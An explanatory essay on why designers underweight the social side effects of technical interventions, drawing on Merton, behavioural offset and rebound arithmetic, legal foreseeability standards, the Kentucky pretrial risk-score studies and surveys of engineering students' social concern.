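# Why Engineers Underweight the Social Side Effects of Technical Interventions

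## What a technical intervention changes besides its target

A technical intervention is a device, program, rule or metric that someone introduces to change an outcome. Examples include a seat belt, a password policy and a hospital's target for waiting times. The person who specifies it is its designer, whether or not that person trained as an engineer. Users, rivals and institutions adjust to the intervention, and their adjustments change the result. Engineers are often accused of modeling the device well but handling these adjustments badly.

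Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, cites a case in which patient deaths rose significantly after a hospital introduced a computerised system for entering doctors' orders, which was meant to reduce medical error. Andrews quotes the explanation that the system did not perform in practice as its backers had expected, though the timing alone does not prove that the system caused the rise.

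### Merton's five sources

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its first systematic treatment in 1936, in a short paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton was most interested in formally organised action, because organisations usually write down what they are trying to do, so an observer can compare the result with the stated purpose. Technical interventions nearly always have a stated purpose, in a specification or a business case. Merton warned readers not to assume that unforeseen effects are bad, and he did not conclude that planning is hopeless.

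Merton's paper gives five reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. The most obvious is ignorance. Finding out more takes time and money, so it is sensible to accept some ignorance. Another reason is error, which means reasoning badly from facts that are within reach. Merton's main example was habit. People assume that a procedure that worked before will work again, and don't check whether the circumstances have changed. A designer who takes a successful product to a country with different roads can make this mistake even with complete knowledge of the product.

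Merton called the next source the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting the intended result so much that one ignores the others. Basic values can have the same effect, because someone who acts out of duty may consider further consequences irrelevant. His example comes from Max Weber's account of the Protestant ethic, in which believers worked hard and spent little for religious reasons, grew rich, and became less austere as a result.

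The last source is self-defeating prediction, where a public forecast changes the behaviour it predicts. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would sink further into misery. Merton argued that socialists who preached this helped workers to organise, which slowed the process. On a smaller scale, a traffic app that shows thousands of drivers the same empty road can lead them to congest it.

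Lack of knowledge only partly explains why engineers underweight social side effects. More research would help designers who don't know enough to predict them, but a designer intent on an immediate result may know enough and still never ask what else the intervention will change.

Merton's title uses the word "unanticipated", which differs in meaning from "unintended". An unintended consequence is one the person acting did not aim for, while an unanticipated consequence is one they did not foresee. Every unanticipated effect is also unintended, since nobody can aim at something that has not occurred to them, but many unintended effects are foreseen. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor doesn't want the patient to be drowsy but expects it, and so advises the patient not to drive. Merton later used the two words as synonyms, and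 "unintended" became the usual term for both. Critics complain that this helps people who foresaw the harm avoid blame.

### Direct effects and behavioural responses

To see what people's adjustments do to an intervention, it helps to split its total effect in two. Let *Y* be the outcome the designer cares about, say the number of injuries per year. Let *x* be the strength of the intervention, for example how much protection a safety device gives. Let *b* be the relevant behaviour, for example how many trips people take. The outcome depends on *x* directly, and it also depends on *b*, which itself depends on *x*. The chain rule of calculus then gives:

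dY/dx = ∂Y/∂x + (∂Y/∂b)(db/dx)

The left-hand side is the total change in the outcome for a small increase in the intervention. The term ∂Y/∂x is the direct effect, the change that would occur if everyone kept behaving as before (the curly ∂ means that only one variable changes). The term db/dx is the behavioural response, or how much people change their behaviour when the intervention gets slightly stronger. Multiplying it by ∂Y/∂b, the effect of behaviour on the outcome, converts it into injuries so that it can be added to the direct effect.

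A designer who tests the device on a bench, or in a simulation where users' behavior is fixed, measures only the direct effect, ∂Y/∂x. Treating that as the total effect assumes either that people will not respond to the device or that their response will not affect the outcome.

The offset is the share of the direct effect that the behavioural response cancels:

offset = −(∂Y/∂b)(db/dx) ÷ (∂Y/∂x)

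The minus sign makes the offset positive when the two parts work in opposite directions. At an offset of 100% the intervention achieves nothing, and above 100% it backfires. The offset is negative when users' response adds to the direct effect, for example if a device reminds them of the danger and they take more care.

Suppose a hypothetical device cuts the risk of injury per trip by 40%, and people feel safer and make 25% more trips. If the old risk per trip and the old number of trips are both set to 1, total risk is now 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, a fall of 25%. Without the extra trips it would have fallen by 40%, so they offset 15 of the 40 percentage points, or 37.5% of the direct effect.

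The number of trips would have to rise by about 67% for the device to achieve nothing, because 0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1.

| Rise in trips | Total risk (before = 1) | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 67% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100% | 1.20 | 150% |

Trips must rise by 67%, not 40%, to cancel a 40% cut in risk per trip, because people take the extra trips at the new lower risk too. In general, if a device cuts risk per trip by a fraction *c*, total risk returns to its original level when trips rise by *c*/(1 − *c*). An 11% rise in trips cancels a 10% cut, while people would have to travel ten times as much as before to cancel a 90% cut. So extra use alone can easily cancel a small improvement but will rarely cancel a large one.

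People may also respond by travelling faster or paying less attention. If the risk per trip then rises from 0.6 back to 0.8, the same 25% increase in trips cancels the whole reduction in total risk, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

(The calculus formula holds for small changes. Anyone who puts a 40% cut and a 25% rise straight into it gets a net fall of 15% and an offset of 62.5%, because it values the extra trips at the old risk. For changes this big it is safer to multiply out the levels, as above.)

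Energy economists call the same ratio the rebound effect. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, define it as the percentage of the forecast energy saving that consumer and market responses offset. In their example, a more efficient air conditioner would save 10 kWh a year if nothing else changed. If responses add 1 kWh, the rebound is 10%. Rebound happens mostly because an efficient machine costs less to run, so people run it more and spend some of what they save on other things that take energy to make or use.

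The forecast in such a calculation usually comes from engineers. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC 2007) reports that analysts commonly estimate savings from basic physical principles and engineering models, and that the savings achieved in practice generally fall short. Behavioural responses are one explanation, but there may be others, and Gillingham and colleagues insist that nobody should label extra energy use "rebound" without showing that the efficiency gain caused it. They also point out that a policy requiring efficient machines may raise their price or change their size or capacity, in which case people are responding to several changes, not just to efficiency. The size of the offsets varies by field and has to be measured.

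The people who make 25% more trips presumably do so because the trips are worth something to them, so it is often wrong to count an offset as a loss. Gillingham and colleagues argue similarly about energy that consumers who respond to a lower running cost show by their choice that they are better off, so the response reduces overall welfare only if the harm to others outweighs those gains. Economists call a harm or benefit to someone other than the person who decides an externality. The extra trips are much easier to call a failure of design if they endanger pedestrians than if they endanger only the traveller. The argument also depends on people knowing what they are choosing. A traveller who thinks the device removes 90% of the risk, when it removes 40%, may be making trips they would not make if they knew the true figure.

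### Left out, forecast wrongly, or given little weight

Suppose the invented device goes on sale with a promise of 40% less risk, but total risk falls by only 25% because people take 25% more trips. The designer may have held the number of trips fixed in the calculation without considering whether it would change. Or the designer may have considered it but forecast wrongly, expecting 5% more trips and a 37% fall in total risk. Or the designer may have forecast the increase correctly but given it little weight, perhaps because the contract paid for a reduction in risk per trip.

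Total risk ends up at 0.75 whichever of these failures occurred, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the designer believed beforehand, such as forecasts, design documents or meeting minutes. The distinction matters because the failures need different remedies. A checklist that prompts designers to think about users may help someone who would otherwise have left them out, but it does little for someone who already knows what users will do and has a reason to go ahead anyway.

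People can also be right to give a foreseen response little weight. The doctor with the drowsy patient weighed the side effect against pain relief and may well have judged correctly. Strictly speaking, Merton's paper doesn't cover such cases, because it is about unanticipated consequences.

Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School studies "predictable surprises", such as the failure of the New Orleans levees during Hurricane Katrina. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2014), he said the answer to "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" often lies somewhere in between. People see something they can't quite interpret, but they don't find out more because they are busy and suspect that knowing more would not make them happier. A designer in that position has left people's response out of the model, despite having at least a hint that it belonged there.

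### Underweight compared with what?

Saying that designers "underweight" social effects requires a benchmark for how much weight those effects should get. Two benchmarks are in common use, and the law has worked-out versions of both.

One benchmark for foresight is what could have been known at the time. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs liability for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 11, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, the relevant period includes the time under that control, so knowledge that emerges after the launch can also count. The directive covers injury, damage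 to property and loss of data, which is much narrower than social side effects in general. But its standard of foresight is demanding, because a finding can be part of the state of knowledge even if it was published in a discipline the designer has never read.

The other benchmark is what other people would have foreseen. Negligence law uses the "reasonable person" for this. According to a chapter of an American casebook, CALI's *Negligence*, courts ask what such a person would have done or should have known, not what the defendant actually thought. The chapter includes an English case from 1856, *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks*. The company had fitted its water mains with fire plugs, which worked well for 25 years until the extraordinary frost of 1855 forced one out and flooded a house. The court found no negligence because the company had guarded against the kind of frost that prudent people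 would have expected from experience.

People react to devices, and lawmakers expect designers to allow for some of those reactions. A European Union directive requires courts to consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" when they judge whether it is defective. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

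How foreseeable a response looks depends on how it is described. It is easy to predict that people will travel more once travel feels safer, but not that they will travel exactly 25% more. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects this to become a central dispute when autonomous AI agents injure people in the United States. The injured will describe the risk in general terms, and developers will argue that the particular chain of events was too novel to predict. Abungu wants courts to use broad categories when they decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, arguing in part that developers chose performance over predictability when they built the system and should not benefit from its being hard to predict. Because almost any harm is foreseeable under a broad enough description, Abungu would still have courts examine the facts closely at the later stages of a case to stop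 liability from spreading too far.

Foreseeing an effect does not settle how much weight it deserves. For that, the casebook uses a rule of thumb from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. If *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* its size and *B* the burden of preventing it, liability depends on whether *B* is less than *P* × *L*. CALI cautions that this does not produce verdicts mechanically, but it roughly defines "underweight". A designer underweights a response by passing up a precaution whose burden would have been less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

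A designer can fail one benchmark and meet the other. Suppose a published study describes a response that nearly everybody, engineer or not, would have overlooked. A designer who overlooks it falls short of what could have been known but does no worse than other people would have done. The comparison with other people is needed to show that *engineers* underweight social effects, but not to show that interventions go wrong more often than necessary.

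Much of the disagreement about causes is over whether engineers do worse than other people. Andrews observes that people sometimes treat the failure to anticipate harm as a moral lapse, when it could equally be a matter of competence or incentives. One explanation blames abstraction, the practice of describing a system by a few chosen features, which leaves people out of the model before anyone can consider them. Another blames engineering education, and implies that engineers should do worse than similar people who trained in something else. If the cause is instead equilibrium neglect, a general habit of judging a change as though other people would not adjust to it, engineers should do about as badly as everyone else. On the incentives explanation, designers could work out how people would respond, but have little reason to look, or to act on what they find, when others bear the consequences.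 The same designers should then do better once they bear those consequences themselves. Sceptics doubt there is much to explain, because critics remember the failures, already know how they ended, and may be counting as oversights some effects that the designers foresaw and accepted.

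## The view that designers leave people out of the model

Engineering depends on abstraction, the habit that some critics blame for engineers' mistakes about people. Nobody could design a bridge or a database while thinking about everything it will affect. So designers draw a boundary around the part they are working on, describe what goes in and what comes out, and ignore the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer science students meet this idea on about their first day. Students learn to treat a component as a "black box", for which they need to know only the inputs, the outputs and how the two are related.

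The argument from there to neglected social effects has four steps:

1. A design needs a boundary, because a designer who leaves nothing out will never finish.
2. Designers put the boundary where they can specify behaviour. They can state what a program will do with each input, but they can't write a similar statement for a judge or a competitor.
3. People therefore end up outside the boundary, or appear only as a source of inputs.
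4. Designers then judge success inside the same boundary, for example by a program's accuracy on test data.

Judging success only by what is inside the model's boundary probably does the most damage. A designer who forgot about users would normally get a surprising result and learn from it. But if the tests cover only the device, the results look good however users respond, and nothing prompts the designer to redraw the boundary to include them.

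On this view, an engineer who cares a great deal about users can still make this mistake, because users were abstracted out of the problem before the engineer began to weigh anything. Abstraction therefore mainly explains why designers leave out people's responses. It is a weaker explanation for cases where designers forecast a response wrongly, or foresee it and go ahead.

### Hayek's engineer and Scott's forester

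The economist Friedrich Hayek made a version of this argument in essays of the early 1940s, later collected as *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952). Hayek describes an engineer who works in a small, closed world with a single goal, a known stock of materials and control over everyone involved. In that world, a best solution exists and the engineer can calculate it.

Hayek didn't think this was foolish, because the engineer buys steel at a market price that already reflects how much other people want the steel for something else. The engineer can therefore take some account of the rest of society without thinking about it. This no longer works when engineers propose to run a whole economy by the same method, because there is then no market outside the plan to supply the prices. A planner also can't gather all the scattered knowledge of local circumstances that traders use every day.

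On this view, a model can have a narrow boundary as long as something else supplies the information it leaves out. Prices do this for steel, but not for pollution that nobody pays for or for a judge's reluctance to release a defendant.

The political scientist James C. Scott supplied historical cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), beginning with foresters in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Prussia and Saxony who wanted to predict the revenue from state forests. They counted trees as volumes of saleable timber, then replanted the forests to suit the count, in straight rows of mostly Norway spruce. Peasants lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that had never appeared in the foresters' tables. The first crop of spruce did very well, partly because it grew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Later crops did worse, but the damage took about a century to become clear, and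 until then the method looked successful to anyone who considered only timber.

In another of Scott's cases, people changed what they did. The French state taxed houses by counting doors and windows, which was a quick way to estimate their size, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. (This is an early example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target.)

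Every government needs simplifications such as maps and censuses, so Scott didn't blame simplification alone. The worst disasters in the book, such as Soviet collectivisation, also required planners with great confidence in science, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. Where people can refuse a bad plan, the planners presumably find out sooner what they left out. Scott also thought that large companies simplify as much as governments do, so he didn't share Hayek's trust in markets.

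### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues criticise researchers in their own field, who try to make machine-learning systems fair by building a mathematical definition of fairness into the algorithm. They argue that fairness is a property of a court or of an employer's hiring process, and that a score used inside the court can't be fair on its own. They say researchers should analyse the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, rules and organisations that determine what it does in use. They describe five traps that designers can fall into when they consider only the technology.

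The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. The developer of a risk score for defendants might guarantee that, with certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. In doing so, the developer assumes that judges follow the score. If they follow it only some of the time, the real disparity may be larger, and if they override it more often for one group than another, the guarantee may be worthless.

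Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a solution to a setting with different people and rules. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied lighting equipment and generators that French engineers had developed for a project in West Africa. The equipment failed there, and the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people there metered and paid for electricity.

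The formalism trap concerns the goal itself. In American employment law, a hiring test attracts suspicion if one group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Computer scientists turned this 80% rule into a formal measure of discrimination. But in law, the 80% figure is only the start of the inquiry. A court then asks whether the test is related to the job, and whether the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have discriminated less. These questions are harder to write as a formula, and an algorithm can satisfy the ratio without addressing them.

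In the ripple effect trap, a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the organisation around it. Selbst and colleagues cite Stephen Barley's study of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals as an example. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and once the scanner arrived, they also fought over who could run it and who could interpret its images. The scanner's designers surely did not have this conflict in mind.

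Finally, solutionism is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. A state that wants to jail fewer people before trial, for example, could presume that anyone charged with a nonviolent offence should be released. A team that starts from a risk score and keeps adding social context to it never compares the score with that policy.

The formalism trap is a mistake about what the goal means, and the solutionism trap is a mistake about whether to build anything, so neither is about how people respond. Selbst and colleagues accept that avoiding the traps makes systems less portable, since a system that fits one court's judges and rules will not transfer to the next court. Their cases are illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often designers fall into any of the traps. There are good measurements for the framing trap, though.

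### Risk scores and judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must put up money first. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites a calculation by Jon Kleinberg and others that jail populations could fall by 42% with no change in crime if an algorithm made these decisions, but in practice judges make them.

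Kentucky has used risk assessments since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. By spring 2011, a court officer used a checklist to add up points for things like missed court dates and pending cases, then telephoned a judge and reported the risk as low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The judge decided within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

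Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by about 4. Megan Stevenson's longer study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare trends before and after the law. Among all defendants, the release rate rose from 63% to 67%. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but over time they drifted back towards their old habits.

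The offset defined earlier doesn't apply to this result, because a recommendation changes nothing unless judges act on it and so has no direct effect to cancel. The 37 points are the effect under full compliance, and the actual effect in Kentucky was about 11% of that.

Albright asked whether the recommendation changed anything by itself, given that judges could already hear the risk level. The data cover about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. High-risk defendants never received the recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to get "lenient bail", meaning release without a money condition, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

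Albright also compared defendants just either side of the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, crossing the cut-off made a difference of 13.7 points to the chance of lenient bail. Some of that had nothing to do with the recommendation, since defendants with 14 points also carried a "high risk" label and more often had a felony record. Before the law, those factors alone made a difference of 6.1 points. Subtracting leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation, against a base rate of 16%. (The figure falls to 6.2 if one allows for judges who ignored risk levels until the law required them to look. There were also only three months of data from before the law, so the 6.1 is a noisy estimate.)

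Albright's 15-point rise in lenient bail is consistent with Stevenson's 4-point rise in release, because Albright counts decisions not to require money and Stevenson counts people who got out. Before the law, judges waived money bail in only about a third of cases, yet more than 60% of defendants got out, so many must have paid. For them, waiving the money made no difference to whether they went home.

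Why would judges respond to a recommendation that told them nothing new about the defendant? Albright's model compares two expected costs. A judge will require money if

P(misconduct) × cost of a visible mistake > P(detention) × cost of detention

where the left side is the expected cost of lenient bail and the right side is the expected cost of demanding money. With invented numbers, suppose the judge sees a 10% chance of misconduct and puts the public blame for it at 8 units, for an expected cost of 0.8. Demanding money would keep the defendant in jail with 60% probability, at a cost of 1 unit, for an expected cost of 0.6. The judge demands money. Now suppose the law recommends release, so that the judge can blame the legislature if something goes wrong, and the cost of a mistake halves to 4 units. Lenient bail now has an expected cost of 0.4, and the judge chooses it, although the defendant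 is exactly as risky as before. Judges in Kentucky face elections, which makes this plausible. Albright did not observe the judges' reasoning, however, and says only that the results are consistent with it.

Judges also responded unevenly. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. The recommendation raised lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this difference was between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright estimated a separate response for each judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who fell into the framing trap by examining only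 the rule would have reported about a third of the gap that defendants experienced.

Kentucky's judges don't seem to be unusual. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment and disagreed about its value in sentencing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts. It describes judges who faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny and cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

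It is much less clear that anybody in Kentucky forgot about judges. Legislators wrote the override into the law. They also set a cut-off that covered 90% of cases, at a time when judges were waiving money bail in 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing, so the legislators seem to have wanted to change judges' behaviour. The results alone don't show whether they forecast more compliance than they got or accepted overrides as a consequence of leaving decisions to judges.

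### Omissions in a Dutch specification

Documents that designers write before they build anything are better evidence of what they left out. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, analysed one from the Netherlands. They define a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical information about its context and causes problems when it is put back there. To analyse a misabstraction, they name the part of the system concerned, the factor designers dropped, the resulting mismatch between where the product was designed and where it is used, the weakness this leaves in the product, and the consequence.

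The Dutch public employment agency, UWV, had invited companies to bid for a system to match jobseekers with jobs by their skills. The invitation ran to 17 documents, six of which dealt with system requirements. De Troya and colleagues found four omissions:

- The documents set no measure of how good the matches should be, and no minimum standard.
- Caseworkers could send the supplier feedback on the matches, but it was unclear whether they would be able to see why the system had made them.
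- Jobseekers had no complaints procedure connected to the system.
- The documents covered data protection law but not discrimination law.

Because the standard is missing, a supplier could fulfil the contract with a system that made poor recommendations, or that worked much worse for some groups of jobseekers, and nobody would have to measure either problem. The omission about feedback could then hide these problems. Caseworkers who can't tell why the system made a match may stop commenting, and the developers may take their silence as a sign that the system is working well.

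These are predictions, since nobody had yet built the system. De Troya and colleagues also acknowledge that UWV may already have a general complaints procedure.

The abstraction explanation also fits this case poorly for another reason. A minimum accuracy, with results broken down by group, is among the easiest software requirements to specify. If designers include the behaviour they can specify, they should have included those requirements. The documents also covered privacy and security at length, although both depend heavily on what people do. UWV's omissions therefore don't follow a division between machines and people. De Troya and colleagues suggest that staff in such organisations may hesitate to raise discrimination for fear of criticism. If so, incentives explain the omissions better than abstraction does.

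### When a boundary is badly drawn

Every model omits something, so a critic can always find an omission. Selbst and colleagues concede that a model of everyone who interacts with a system would lose the benefits of abstraction. They ask only that a model include at least one social element, such as an institution or a regulation, along with the technical ones.

This view is too simple, because many designers already model people. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers of automated vehicles who model the human driver in the next lane. The car plans its lane change around what that driver will probably do, and switches to a safer plan if the driver does something unexpected. Andrus and colleagues say that wider effects, such as whether automated vehicles lead people to drive more, need deeper study. These engineers model people mostly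 in the one-to-one encounters that they know how to write as equations.

Widening a model can also make it worse. Selbst and colleagues themselves warn that, when information is limited, approximations are "as likely to make things worse as better". Suppose the hypothetical safety device from earlier will lead people to make 25% more trips. A designer who assumes no change is wrong by 25 points, a squared error of 25² = 625. A designer who makes an unbiased forecast of the change with a standard error of 40 points will do worse on average, with a mean squared error of 40² = 1,600. By this measure, an unbiased estimate of a response improves the forecast only if its standard error is smaller than the response.

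Poor data still don't justify ignoring a response completely. The designer could count the noisy estimate at 28% of its face value (625 ÷ 2,225), which would cut the mean squared error to about 450, lower than either ignoring the response or using the full estimate. But to choose that weight, the designer needs a rough idea of how large the response is.

Some very successful engineers included people in their models from the start. The sociologist John Law uses the term "heterogeneous engineering" for designing machines and the human arrangements around them together. The historian Thomas P. Hughes describes an example, Thomas Edison's electric lighting, in *Networks of Power* (1983). Edison's team started from the price of gas light, because customers would compare the two. Copper wire was a major cost, so the team looked for a high-resistance filament, which needs less current for the same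 power and therefore thinner wire. Edison's side also courted New York's aldermen, whose permission it needed to lay cables under the streets. Historians tend to pick successes, so this case isn't evidence of how common such engineers are, but it does show that engineering methods don't require leaving people out of the model. It may matter that customers and aldermen could have stopped the project, since not everyone a technology affects has that power.

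An omission alone doesn't show that a model's boundary is badly drawn. A critic can check whether the response the model left out would have changed the decision. A designer who had known that the safety device would lead to 25% more trips would probably have launched it anyway. If the device leads to twice as many trips, it backfires, and the omission was serious.

It also matters what the designer could have found out, and at what cost. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies to learn whether judges will follow a score before a state adopts it everywhere. Kentucky could have tried its recommendation in a few counties first, probably at little cost compared with a statewide reform that delivered about a tenth of its potential. By Learned Hand's rule, skipping such a cheap trial counts as underweighting judges' response.

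Designers can also claim more than their tests show. A developer who tests a score on past cases and says that it ranks defendants accurately is claiming only what was tested. If the developer uses the same tests to promise fairer bail decisions, the promise also depends on how judges use the score, which the tests did not cover.

Designers can draw a model's boundary badly for reasons other than abstraction. The best evidence that abstraction was the cause would be specifications and test plans from before the launch that never mention people's response, together with designers who change the design once someone points it out.

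## The view that engineering education narrows concern

Designers have to leave something out of a model, but abstraction alone doesn't explain why they so often leave out people. On another view, engineering students learn this habit during their degrees. They arrive fairly interested in how technology affects people, and their courses teach them that such questions are not real engineering. If so, students should care less about social effects when they graduate than when they started, and their concern should fall further than that of similar students in other subjects.

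Erin Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) is the best-known case for this view. Cech is a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering. According to eCampus News (2014), Cech worries that students consider public welfare problems irrelevant when they design something, not that they are unaware of them. This is mainly a failure to give social effects enough weight. Over time, students could also stop noticing these effects, because people tend to stop looking for things they consider irrelevant.

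### Three beliefs

Cech blames three beliefs that are common in engineering culture. One is depoliticisation, the belief that engineers can and should set cultural and social concerns aside when they do "real" engineering. In *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013), a Rice University press release, Cech gives the example that engineering courses rarely make time to discuss whether to make a computer faster and more expensive, or simpler and easier for more people to get.

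The next belief, technical/social dualism, is that engineering work divides into "technical" and "social" tasks and that the technical ones rank higher. An engineer might accept that somebody should interview users but think the job is best left to colleagues who are weaker at mathematics.

The last is meritocratic belief, which holds that people succeed through talent, training and effort, and fail for lack of them. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask whether a design will make life harder for people who are already badly off. It might also affect how designers interpret behavioural responses. If staff find a way round a safety procedure, a designer with this belief may blame careless staff and leave the procedure alone. (Cech applies the idea mainly to inequality, so this is an extension of the argument.)

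### What happened to 326 students

Cech followed 326 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at four colleges in Massachusetts. Of these, 55% attended MIT, and the rest attended the University of Massachusetts, Smith College (a women's college) or Olin College (which teaches only engineering). The students answered a survey every spring and another 18 months after graduation.

For three of Cech's four measures, students rated how important something was to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). They rated professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth measure, "social consciousness", averaged how much students personally cared about helping people in need, promoting racial understanding, making society better and taking part in community life.

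Average social consciousness fell from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the fourth. That is a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is real but fairly small. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, gives a breakdown for all four measures, based on 245 students from the same colleges and entering year:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 3 or 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
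| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

The largest fall was in the item closest to behavioural responses, understanding how people use machines. However, students were rating its importance to a successful career. A student who has done an internship may have noticed that employers don't promote people for understanding users, and lowered the rating without caring any less. In that case the rating reflects the incentives in engineering jobs more than anything taught in the classroom. The social consciousness items avoid this problem because they are about what students personally value, but they are less relevant to design.

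*Culture of disengagement in engineering education* reports that interest in public welfare did not recover after college among graduates who took engineering jobs.

To find out whether the programmes were responsible, Cech asked students how much their programme valued ethical and social issues, the policy implications of engineering, general education and writing. Students who rated their programme one point higher on ethical and social issues later scored 0.26 to 0.35 points higher on each of the four measures. Cech concludes that programmes shape what students believe, and the 2010 paper calls the relationship causal.

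This evidence is not strong enough to support that conclusion, because the students themselves rated the programmes, and a student who already cares about ethics may notice more of it in lectures. The link is also weaker for changes in students' beliefs than for the level of those beliefs. In the 2010 analysis, perceived emphasis on ethics, policy and broad education, together with gender and college, explained about 6% of the variation in how social consciousness changed. These factors explained none of the variation in the item that fell most, understanding how people use machines. Students' own concern fell between the first and third years, even though they thought their programmes valued ethical and social issues slightly more in the third year (2.95 out of 4, against 2.81 in the first).

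The differences between colleges don't support the theory much either. Olin and Smith had new programmes that tried to emphasise ethical engagement, yet their students ended up with much the same beliefs as students at the other colleges. Smith was a partial exception, since its students rated professional and ethical responsibilities about half a point higher than MIT's did. Cech suggests that accreditation and the need to look legitimate push unusual programmes back towards the norm. A simpler possibility is that the cause lies outside the curriculum. UMBC, a university in Maryland, quotes Cech as accepting that young adults in general may grow more cynical, but saying it is a problem if engineering education does nothing to counteract this. Her complaint is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the claim that engineering education narrows concern.

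### Later students

Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, repeated part of Cech's study with students who started in 2015 at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines. They used four nearly identical social consciousness items. Among 278 students who answered in both their first and final years, the average went from 2.97 to 2.95, which is no real change. (They used a four-point scale. Cech's 2010 paper also describes four points, though Cech's later slides say five, and if the slides are right the two sets of scores are harder to compare.)

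Chance alone probably doesn't explain why one study found a decline of 0.20 and the other 0.02. The results differ by about 2.3 standard errors, even on a cautious calculation that ignores the precision gained by surveying the same people twice.

Timing may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Cech's 2010 analysis, students' concern for promoting racial understanding fell by 0.39 points, more than two-fifths of the combined fall across the four items. In the later study, students came to care more about racial understanding. Howland and colleagues point out that these students were at college during the 2016 presidential election and an intense national argument about race. The colleges also differed. More than half of Cech's sample attended MIT, a private university, while most of the later sample attended two public ones, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue.

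Howland and colleagues also asked whether "surprising and risky uses of new technologies" are entirely the responsibility of the people who use them. Far more students disagreed in their final year than at the start. This is probably the survey question closest to the problem of behavioural responses, and the answers changed in the opposite direction to what Cech's theory predicts.

Less encouragingly, students in all three surveys ranked social considerations last out of seven, and health and safety first. Howland and colleagues suspect that "social" was too vague a label. In any case, students gave the same ranking within weeks of arriving, before their courses could have had much influence. Ranking safety highly may not help engineers anticipate behavioural responses, because they can care a great deal about injuries and still assume that people will make the same number of trips with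 a safer device.

Of the 757 students who answered the first survey, only 226 answered all three. Those 226 and the rest had similar scores at the start, but that doesn't show that they changed in the same way afterwards.

An average can also stay stable while individual scores rise and fall. Between September 2012 and March 2014, engineering students at five American institutions repeatedly answered questions about their responsibility to help society. Scores did not change significantly for 57% of the students, fell for 23% and rose for 20%. The students whose scores fell had started with more positive attitudes than the others. Some of that decline is likely to be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an unusually high score to score closer to average the next time.

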